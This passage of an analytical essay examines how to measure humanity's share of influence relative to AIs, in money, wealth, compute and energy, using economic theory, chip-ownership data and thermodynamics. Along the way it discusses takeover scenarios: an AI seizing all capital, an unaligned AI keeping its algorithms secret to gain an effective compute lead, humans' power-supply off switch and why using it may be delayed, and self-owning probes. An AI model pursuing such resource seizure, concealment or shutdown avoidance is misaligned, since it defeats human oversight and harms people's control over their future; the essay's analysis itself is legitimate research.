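Growiec and colleagues do not think the two economies are certain to coexist peacefully. Both need energy, land and minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might decide to take all the capital for itself. In that final stage, humans receive whatever the AI chooses to give them.

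### What a title is worth

The most basic objection to measuring influence in money is that property can be seized. A title is a record that courts and police enforce, and it is useful to its holder only while they can make others comply. If AIs become far more powerful than any court, the record may be worth nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law at that point to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, adds that property has not historically survived changes this large.

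Assadi instead reads the history as evidence that secure property can protect even those who could not defend themselves. An ice-cream seller on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon but is still safe from it. Even conquerors have rarely taken everything. For example, some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The clearest exception he knows of is Tasmania in the 19th century, where the gap in technology was enormous and there was no authority for the colonists to negotiate with.

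He concludes from this that seizure is more likely if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if AIs gradually join mixed organisations. By this standard, the dual economy is dangerous in the long run even while it is peaceful, because the AIs' own economy becomes increasingly self-contained.

Titles could also survive because of how companies train their AIs. If AIs serve their users, obey the law and accept correction from a board, the existing legal order might continue, especially since the officials and executives in charge would mostly be wealthy and have an interest in preserving it. But shareholders do not write the rules that their company's AI follows. If the directors and engineers who write them chose to serve themselves, a large shareholding might confer no power.

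Alexander takes a middle position. He thinks present wealth will determine who gets what only on a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. If he is right, wealth share is an accurate measure only in that narrow range of futures. In the rest, either there is no human wealth left to measure, or everyone has so much that people no longer need to worry about their share.

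Even secure legal ownership may give little control. Millidge points out that investors usually know much less about a company than its managers do and can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to widen this gap, so humans could lose practical control of the economy long before their share of its ownership fell.

Distance would weaken titles further. Within a country, a government can punish theft after it happens. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. A deed to a distant galaxy would therefore be worth little unless somebody could prevent the theft.

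One could try to correct the wealth share for such risks by multiplying each holding by the chance that its owner will keep it. If humans had 99% of the wealth and there was an even chance that AIs would take all of it, their expected share would be 49.5%. Small risks also add up over long periods. With a 1% chance of seizure each year, humans would have only about a 20% chance of keeping their property for 159 years, the time it took humans, whose wealth grew more slowly, to fall to half in the earlier example.

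Market prices do not make this correction automatically. They would reflect a risk that threatened every owner equally, such as war, because buyers would pay less for everything. But if AIs might seize factories from humans and never from each other, an AI buyer would still pay full price for a factory. The human owner's accounts would then show its full value, and humanity's wealth share would look as high as if its property were safe.

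## How prices change a share counted in money

Even if everyone's property is safe, a share counted in money can mislead, because it multiplies quantities by prices. It can stay the same while the quantities change completely.

Suppose people supply 60 units of human service a year, such as concerts and lessons, and machines supply 40 units of goods. Every unit costs $1, so total output is $100 and the human share is 60%. Years later, people still supply 60 units of service, but machines supply 4,000 units of goods, and a unit of service costs as much as 100 units of goods. The service is now worth 6,000 units of goods and total output is worth 10,000, so the human share is still 60%. At the old prices, the human share would be $60 out of $4,060, or about 1.5%.

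### Old prices, new prices and chains

Using the new prices for both dates gives yet another answer. The original 60 units of service would have been worth 6,000 goods, compared with only 40 actual goods, so the human share fell from 99.3% to 60%. Choosing between these figures is an example of the index number problem, which Diewert's *Basic Index Number Theory* (2020) describes as the question of how to combine millions of prices and quantities into a few summary numbers.

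| Prices used | Human share at the start | Human share later | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each date's own prices | 60% | 60% | not comparable |
| Old prices for both dates | 60% | 1.5% | 40.6 times |
| New prices for both dates | 99.3% | 60% | 1.66 times |

Economists call the old-price measure of growth a Laspeyres index and the new-price measure a Paasche index. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity* (2025), a draft chapter of its manual for national accounts, finds no reason in principle to prefer one to the other. It favours a compromise, the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two. In the example, the Fisher index gives growth by a factor of 8.2.

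For long periods, statisticians usually use a *chained* index, which compares each year with the one before, using up-to-date prices, and multiplies the results together. If goods stay at 40% of spending throughout, each 1% increase in goods adds about 0.4% to output. A hundredfold increase in goods therefore multiplies output by 100^0.4, or about 6.3.

The economist Charles Jones, writing for the San Francisco Fed (2002), uses the example of an economy that produces computers and oranges to explain the advantage of chaining. Only computer production grows, and consumers always spend half their income on each good. Even so, oranges' share of output measured at fixed old prices eventually falls almost to zero.

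However, a chained index cannot give a share, because its parts do not add up to its total. If output in the example starts at 100, its chained total later reaches about 631, while machine goods alone come to 4,000. Dividing the second figure by the first would give machines 634% of output. Jones therefore considers the share at current prices more informative. In actual American data, investment in equipment and software rose from about 6% of output in 1950 to 10% in 2000 at current prices, but the ratio of the inflation-adjusted figures rose from 3% to nearly 12%.

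*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows that chained growth can also depend on the route an economy takes. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People are better off, but measured growth slows as they spend more on quartets. If the quartets later disappear, people have as much food as they would have had anyway, yet measured output is permanently lower than if quartets had never been invented. The problem goes away if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way however rich they are, but real people have different tastes and divide their spending differently as they get richer.

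Trammell does not think using old prices would help. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, valuing it all at today's prices would show an enormous economic boom, when the only change was that juice had become free. The 1.5% figure has the same defect, because it values the four-thousandth machine good as highly as the fortieth.

### What the human share can buy

The right prices for measuring influence are those at which people could exchange what they have for what shapes the future. Suppose that AIs own all the machines in the example, and that people and AIs each spend 60% of their income on human service and 40% on goods. People earn the equivalent of 6,000 goods and spend 2,400 on goods, so they get 60% of the 4,000 goods. Their share of income at current prices is also 60%, so that measure is exactly right here, and 1.5% is far too low.

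This result depends on AIs wanting concerts and lessons. If they want nothing that people make, people can sell services only to one another and get no machine goods. Without trade between the two groups, no market sets a price for human services in machine goods, so the human share could be almost any figure, depending on the exchange rate a statistician chose. Patel raised a similar concern in a June 2026 discussion with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. He said people would spend some of their money on automated goods, but machines would not want a human barista to make them coffee.

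The measured share also depends on how much people buy from each other. Suppose the AIs keep their taste for human service, but people lose interest in it and spend everything on goods. The AIs still spend 2,400 goods on service, which now buys all 60 units, so the price drops to 40 goods per unit. People get the same 2,400 goods as before, but their share of income falls from 60% to 37.5%.

### Whether labour keeps its share of income

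Labour's share, the part of total income that people receive for their work, has long been around 60%. In the example, it stays at 60% only because the price of human service rises exactly as fast as the supply of goods. If a unit of service cost 50 goods instead, labour's share would fall to 43%, and if it cost 200, the share would rise to 75%.

Trammell explains in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that in standard economic models, labour's share of income falls towards zero as automation becomes complete. If machines can do everything people can and vastly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income, just as everyone outside Italy together earns more than the Italians. Wages could still rise, in the same way that Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world.

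Trammell then gives the best case against this conclusion. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that buyers want them partly because a person provides them. Suppose a consumer's utility is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine goods and L the amount of human work. Machine goods can provide up to ten units of utility and human work only one. But each additional machine good adds less utility than the last, and prices depend on how much utility an additional unit adds. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending rises from about 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

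Most models rule this out because they treat output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines, always at the same price. Labour can then keep its share only if making machines also requires people. If machines and consumer goods are instead separate goods whose relative prices can change, robots could build more robots with no human help while concerts stayed scarce and became relatively more expensive.

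In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a lasting "relational sector" of this kind, including teaching, nursing and hospitality as well as the arts. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors such as farming and services to changes in what people wanted as they grew richer, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. He accepts that labour's share may fall, though not to zero.

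The experiment shows that buyers care who made a picture, but it doesn't show how much of their income they would spend on human work if they were a hundred times richer. Trammell expects labour's share to fall towards zero anyway, mainly because machines will keep producing new kinds of goods. Singing remains a tiny part of the economy because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend nearly everything on singers. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because many other drinks appeared.

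Human company also takes time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may skip a human performance even when it is free. Some machine goods may stay valuable however many there are, because people need more of them than their rivals have. Trammell's examples include weapons, legal services and political persuasion. Competition for influence could therefore lower labour's share by itself, because rivals would keep wanting more machines. The most patient savers, human or AI, could also lower it as they come to own most of the wealth, if they want capital for its own sake and spend little on human work.

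Both sides cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, which supports Imas. Yet labour's share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital, which supports Trammell. Neither finding comes from an economy in which machines could run without people. Trammell pointed out in the discussion with Patel that even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half the income across the whole supply chain. Imas wants surveys of how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in each service, but, as Patel replied, nobody can survey demand for goods that do not exist yet.

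Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a labour share of zero requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow without limit, which requires its returns to stay high enough forever to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because existing machines soon become obsolete. Albrecht finds it more plausible that capital's share rises to perhaps 60% or 70% and stops there, which would leave workers with far more than Trammell expects. Trammell thinks a labour share stuck below 5%, or kept up by the earnings of a handful of star entertainers, would have much the same effect on who has influence as a share of zero.

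### Income or wealth

Humanity's share of income is labour's share plus the share earned by the machines people own. This assumes that machines are the only form of wealth and earn everything that labour does not.

| Case | Labour's share of income | Human share of income | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own all the machines | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| People own half the machines | 60% | 80% | 50% |
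| AIs own all the machines | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Labour earns nothing and people own half the machines | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives a two-in-three chance that within 100 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive. But he does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Dividends would come from stocks that people own, which count towards the human share of wealth. Charity from AIs would be human income, but it would not come from human wealth, and the AIs could stop giving it.

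The share of wealth matters more than the share of income for influence over the long-run future, because wealth remains available for later decisions. Income matters mainly through the part people save. If labour's share of income stays at 60% forever, people start with half the machines and save a tenth of their income, and AIs reinvest everything, the human share of the machines falls to about 17%. At that point, people still receive 67 of every 100 units of income but save only 6.7, while AIs receive and save 33. People therefore buy about 17% of the new machines, which keeps their share steady.

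Ownership of capital can also give power that its income does not reflect. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, with little effect on income inequality. But a few owners who held most of the capital would have worrying political and military power even if capital earned only a small part of total income.

One could add the present value of future wages to the wealth share, but workers cannot sell decades of future work today and buy data centres with the proceeds. Future wages are therefore less flexible than machines of the same estimated value. Forecasting them also depends on which side is right about labour's future share of income.

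National accounts may miss much of what AIs own and earn. Patel asked whether labour's share could be high in a world with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at other stars. Trammell thought it could, "the way we usually count it". If the accounts left out what probes that owned themselves built for their own use, most recorded income might go to human workers even as the probes took over more and more solar systems.

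### When a forecast moves the share

Measuring wealth instead of income adds another kind of price change. The price of a machine or a company depends on what buyers expect it to earn, so a change in expectations can change the human share before anybody produces or trades anything.

Suppose people own land and houses worth 60, and AIs own shares in AI companies worth 40. The companies pay out 1 a year, and investors require a 5% return and expect the payments to grow by 2.5% a year. The standard formula divides the payment by the required return minus the growth rate, which gives 1/(0.05 − 0.025) = 40. If investors raise their growth forecast to 3.75% overnight, the shares are worth 80, and the human share of wealth falls from 60% to 43%. If they go back to their old forecast the next day, the human share returns to 60%.

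Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the dividends that companies pay, but warn that share prices may still fall. One possible reason is that investors who expect rapid growth may demand higher returns, which reduces the present value of every future payment. Higher required returns could also lower the price of land, so the human share could rise or fall.

Such a change partly reflects a real change in what AIs can buy. An AI whose shares have doubled in price can sell some of them that morning and buy twice as many computer chips as it could the day before. But if all the AIs tried to sell at once, the price would fall, so the new figure overstates what they could buy together. And if the new forecast is right, the companies already had those prospects the day before, when the human share was measured at 60%.

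Averaging prices over a year or more would smooth out brief swings in opinion, but it would also make real changes slower to show up. Valuing everything at the prices of a fixed date would remove the jumps, but nobody can now trade at those prices. Counting physical units, such as chips, avoids both problems because a new forecast does not change how many chips anybody owns.

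## Computing power as the measure

The main argument for measuring influence in computing power, or *compute*, is that if machines do most thinking, whoever directs them will direct most of the world's decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

Compute also fits the symmetry argument better than money does. Two parties with the same chips and software can run equally many copies of the same AI, and either can copy the other's strategy by running the same program. Chips are also flexible, since those used to design medicines today can be used to plan an election campaign tomorrow. The weakness of compute as a measure is that more thinking doesn't always mean more power to decide. A general can order a missile launch after a few seconds' thought, while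 a supercomputer may run for a month to model the weather.

The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent*, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which was released in 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each is about 2.3 times as fast.

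### Four shares in one figure

Saying that a party has 20% of the world's compute could mean that it owns a fifth of the chips, rents them, or gives them their instructions. If the party is AI itself, it could also mean that a fifth of the chips run without any human instruction.

A data centre's owner, its user and the people giving it instructions can all be different. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and its competitor Anthropic as the user. When Anthropic serves customers from rented chips, the customers give the instructions. If a customer's AI agent works alone for days and assigns tasks to other agents, it is debatable how much of that work still counts as following a human instruction.

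Ownership is the best documented of the four. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, because subtracting Meta's roughly 10% from the 71% leaves at most 61% for the other four companies.

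All these figures divide compute among human institutions. No AI owns any of the chips, so humanity's share by ownership is 100%, as it must be wherever the law prevents AIs from owning things.

National shares depend heavily on what one counts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures gigawatts instead of operations, which gives China 11%. The chips Chinese companies own must therefore perform less than half as many operations per watt as everyone else's. *Trends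 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15%, because it covers only 500 large machines.

The figures for who rents or uses the chips differ greatly from the figures for who owns them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, owns very little of its hardware, but at the end of 2025 it used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of all the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also gives estimates for Google DeepMind (1.6 million), Anthropic (1.2 million), Meta's AI laboratory (1 million) and SpaceXAI (0.6 million). DeepMind's figure could be between 1 and 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, outside customers and its other businesses.

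The five developers together used about 6.1 million, probably less than half of what was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how fast shares could change. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, so the shares from the end of 2025 are already out of date.

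Much less is known about whose instructions the chips carry out. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for its own research and the other half to answer requests from around a billion users. But OpenAI had trained the models that answered, so it had decided in advance which requests they would refuse. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts that people see. Engineers give these systems a goal, such as keeping people on the site, and the systems then choose each recommendation without anyone asking for it.

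Epoch AI does not estimate how much compute runs without human instruction, and any estimate would depend on what counts as instruction. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the AI model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser with no human input, although researchers had set up the test. Nearly all of today's compute probably runs on human instructions if setting a task counts as instruction, but a large part of it already does not if a person has to approve each step.

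### Chips and brains

These shares all leave out the thinking that people do themselves. Including it requires an estimate of how many operations per second would match a human brain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave a central estimate of 10^15, with a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

An H100 chip is close to the central estimate of a brain's computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates it at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by 16 gives about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or one brain. With 8-bit operations, the chip would equal two brains. At one brain per chip, the world's 8.2 billion people would equal 8.2 billion H100s.

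Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 giant sites, some unfinished, represented about 12 million in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. The last column of the table assumes that this total keeps tripling every year, as the stock did in 2025.

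| Operations per second in one brain | Chips needed to equal 8.2 billion people | Chips' share of all thinking, July 2026 | Chips equal people in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 82 million | 35% | early 2027 |
| 10^15 | 8.2 billion | 0.5% | 2031 |
| 10^17 | 820 billion | 0.005% | 2035 |

On the central estimate, people would still do more than 99% of the combined computing of human brains and AI chips even if an unaligned AI directed every AI chip on Earth. If only chips were counted, humanity's share would be zero. Whether to count brains matters a great deal now, but it will matter less each year if chips keep multiplying. In that case, the ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power moves the date when chips match brains by less than nine years.

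But tripling every year until 2031 would be extremely expensive. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, 8.2 billion of them would cost about $280 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. If compute per dollar keeps improving by about 30% a year, the same computing power would still cost around $26 trillion in 2031. Companies were on course to spend about $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

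Carlsmith's figure also concerns the hardware that would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. It does not measure how much useful thinking today's software gets out of a chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures output directly, in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, could write between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth when running a leading open model. The number of tokens depends mostly on how much text the model has to read before each answer.

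A token is about three quarters of a word, so the upper figure is about 5 million words. A person talking at 150 words a minute for all 16 waking hours would say about 4.3 million words a month. At the upper figure, then, those chips could already produce words faster than humanity could talk, although they have only about 0.1% of the computing power of human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. At the lower figure, each person's allowance equals about 25 minutes of talking a day.

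### Better software and idle chips

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three every year. If everybody gets the improvements at the same time, shares of compute remain as good a measure as before. But suppose an unaligned AI has 10 of every 100 chips and keeps its own algorithms secret. With a one-year lead, it can do as much with those 10 chips as humans could with 30, so it has 25% of the effective total (30 against 90). With a two-year lead, it has half. An AI that does most of its developer's research would be well placed to get such a lead, and counting chips would not reveal it.

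Algorithms are easier to copy than chips, so the lead might not last. The factor of three applies to training a model, and the advantage in running one could be larger or smaller.

Operations per second are an imperfect guide to the hardware too, because a chip that serves AI agents also needs to move data quickly to and from its memory and other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. When Epoch AI fitted its estimates of token output to 111 real tests, the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Two parties with equal numbers of H100-equivalents could therefore get quite different amounts of work from them.

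Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes months. Some chips may also sit in warehouses until the local grid can power them. If humans had 90% of the chips but ran only half of theirs, and AIs ran all of their 10%, the human share of the operations performed would be 82%.

Idle chips still give their owner options, as unspent money does, but they are a poor way to save influence. Nobody can store today's unused operations for next year, and developers typically stop training leading models on a chip design about four years after its release. Growth in the world's total compute is a bigger problem. If it triples every year, a party that has half of it and buys no more will have 17% after one year and less than 6% after two.

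If the measure also left out trivial uses, it would no longer be a count of operations, because deciding which uses are trivial means judging their effects. A system that picks the next video for billions of people may affect the future more than one that helps scientists with their grant applications, even though picking a video seems trivial.

### When someone else controls the power supply

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even against others' resistance. Suppose AIs direct 90% of the world's compute, but humans control every power station. Data centres need electricity to run, so by this definition the AIs would have little power as long as humans were able and willing to switch them off.

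An off switch can stop the machines, but it can't make them think about what humans want. If hospitals, banks and farms all depended on the machines, cutting the power could do so much harm that people might put up with a great deal before doing it. They would also have to notice that something was wrong, and by then they might be relying on the same machines to find out.

The power supply's bargaining value depends on how many people control it. Suppose that machines and electricity together produce 100 and that neither produces anything alone. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide the credit, gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If one AI directs all the machines and there is one electricity supplier, each gets 50. If there are nine suppliers, any of which could power everything, the AI gets 90, because it adds 100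 unless it is the first of the ten to join. The suppliers share the remaining 10. If a government can order all nine to cut the power at once, they count as one party and the AI gets 50 again.

The same reasoning applies to the supply of new chips, which fewer parties control. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Neither company can switch off a chip that is already running, but as long as the world's stock triples every year, a party that cannot buy new chips loses two thirds of its share in a year.

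## Energy and matter as the measure

Running a data centre, growing food, fighting a war and sending a probe to another star all take energy. This is the main argument for measuring influence in physical units, such as joules of energy or kilograms of matter. These units also don't depend on prices, so a new forecast or a change in taste cannot change anybody's share overnight. Nobody can create energy from nothing, so it suits an argument about shares of a finite total.

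The usual unit of energy is the joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

### Free energy and negentropy

The total amount of energy never changes, but its usefulness does. If a partition in a bathtub separates hot water from cold, an engine can run on the heat flowing from one side to the other. If somebody removes the partition, the water mixes until it is all lukewarm, and the engine stops even though the tub holds as many joules as before. The tub has lost its *free energy*, the part of its energy that can do useful work.

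Physicists describe this loss using *entropy*, which reflects how many microscopic arrangements of a system are consistent with its temperature, volume and other visible properties. Mixing the water increases that number, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. *Negentropy* is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. The tub has negentropy while it is divided, but none once the water is lukewarm throughout.

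The Earth receives about 173,000 TW of sunlight and sends almost exactly as much power back into space, so it gains almost no energy. But the sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,500°C, and most of what leaves is infrared radiation from a much cooler planet. Life and industry run on this temperature difference. A share of energy therefore has to mean a share of free energy, which, unlike energy, can be used up.

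### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much energy it takes to forget something. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy falls, and entropy somewhere else must rise by at least as much. If it leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the erasure costs at least

E = kT ln 2

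where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. In a warm room, at 300 K, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. In deep space, where the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 K, it is a hundred times less.

Today's chips use far more energy than this limit. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 120 million times the room-temperature minimum energy for one bit. Each operation involves many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still large enough that one party could get far more thinking than another from the same electricity.

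### Civilisation's energy use

The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That averages 19 TW, or about 2,300 watts per person. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the average person uses about 23 times as much energy outside their body as inside it. The 600 exajoules include only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables. Adding the firewood that people gather for themselves probably brings the total nearer to 20 TW.

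The best-known way to rank civilisations by energy is the *Kardashev scale*. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev described three types. Type I uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, Type II as much as its star gives off, and Type III as much as its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, so Type I now means 10^16 watts, Type II 10^26 and Type III 10^36. For 19 TW, log₁₀ P is 13.28 and K is 0.73. If energy use keeps growing by 1.4% a year, its average growth rate over the past decade, civilisation will reach Type I in about 450 years.

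The Kardashev scale is not much help in measuring humanity's share of energy use. It rates a civilisation's total use, so K would still be 0.73 if AIs used all the energy and people used none. The scale is also logarithmic, so even if it were applied to humanity's use alone, halving that use would lower the rating by only 0.03.

| Flow of energy | Power | Compared with civilisation's use |
|---|---|---|
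| Human bodies | 0.8 TW | 1/23 |
| Civilisation | 19 TW | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 TW | 9,000 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 20 trillion times |

Humanity's share of "all energy" could be 100%, about 0.01% or one part in 20 trillion, depending on which total is used. The choice of total also determines which changes show up in the share. Suppose AIs with their own goals build solar collectors in space that supply 1,900 TW, while people keep their 19 TW. The human share of the energy in use falls from 100% to 1%. The human share of the Sun's output stays at one part in 20 trillion, because that total already included the unused sunlight that the collectors now capture.

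Even the total for energy in use depends on the counting method. The Energy Institute counts electricity from coal by the heat in the coal, and electricity from solar panels by the electricity itself. Suppose people get 1 TW of electricity from coal plants that convert 40% of the heat, and AIs get 1 TW from solar panels. By the Institute's method, people use 2.5 TW and AIs use 1 TW, so people's share is 71%. Counting only electricity makes it 50%. Counting the heat in the coal and all the sunlight that hits the panels, which might convert a fifth of it, raises the AIs' total to 5 TW and lowers people's share to 33%.

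Efficiency causes a similar problem. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, so when drivers switch, their share of energy use falls, though they can travel just as much. About two thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat. Over the past 75 years, energy demand grew six-fold while the world economy grew 14-fold, so each joule now supports more than twice as much output. Countries differ just as much. In 2025 Iran used about a third more energy than Germany, whose economy is several times larger.

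### Data centres' share of electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, 2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the total. They already account for a larger share of growth, with about 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in 2025 and around half of the increase in the United States (IEA, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*).

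The 1.7% figure does not measure AI's share of influence, because data centres also stream films and store email, and the AI systems in them mostly work for people. Electricity use is a poor measure even of how much AI does. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so with a tenfold fall they could have done 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. But many users have moved to tasks such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

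Measuring energy also gives a very different result from measuring operations per second. Data centres run on about 0.055 TW and all human brains use 0.16 TW, at about 20 watts each, so data centres already account for a quarter of the combined energy use. AI chips had only about 0.5% of the combined computing power in July 2026, on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The measures differ so much mainly because, on that estimate, a brain needs far less power than a chip to do the same amount of computing.

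### Energy in the very long run

Most people who want more influence today need something other than energy, such as money, chips or votes. The argument for using free energy as the measure of influence is stronger for the distant future, when technology may have stopped improving and everybody may have the best machines physics allows. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue that more resources and information processing would help a civilisation achieve nearly any goal, from knowledge to happiness.

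Computers can partly avoid Landauer's limit. A *reversible* computer saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state. It erases nothing, so in principle the calculation itself need not use up any free energy. But the computer still has to clear memory for new answers and correct its errors, and both require erasing bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the universe will never cool below about 2.67 × 10^−30 K, because its accelerating expansion produces faint radiation. Each erasure will therefore use at least a minimum amount of free energy, so a civilisation with finite resources can erase only a finite number of bits.

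According to the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, a patient civilisation should wait for the universe to cool. Space will take about 1.4 trillion years to reach its final temperature, and a joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. If a civilisation waited that long and could convert matter into energy, the Earth alone would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. The hypothesis is one possible explanation for why we see no aliens.

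If this is right, we can infer little about influence from a share of free energy unless we know when each party will use its share. Suppose humans have 99% of the free energy and use it now, while an AI with the other 1% waits. The AI would eventually erase about 10^28 times as many bits as humans did.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument confuses energy with free energy. The entropy from an erasure has to go somewhere, but not necessarily into space. In the divided bathtub, an engine running between the hot and cold water could power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold side. No heat would leave the tub, so the temperature outside would make no difference. By the time the water was lukewarm, the engine could have erased as many bits as the tub originally had bits of negentropy,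 whether it ran today or in a trillion years.

Sandberg and colleagues noted that an ordered store of something other than energy could make erasures possible. They presumed that creating such a store would take work, unless nature had left some untapped. Bennett and colleagues answer that the universe is full of things that have not yet reached equilibrium with each other, and that any of these can absorb entropy. On their account, humans with 99% of the negentropy could make 99% of the erasures, even if they used it now and the AI waited.

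Waiting pays only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. At that point it can exploit only the difference between its own lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. For matter with a constant heat capacity C and temperature R, under a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues derive the largest number of bits it can erase:

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T))

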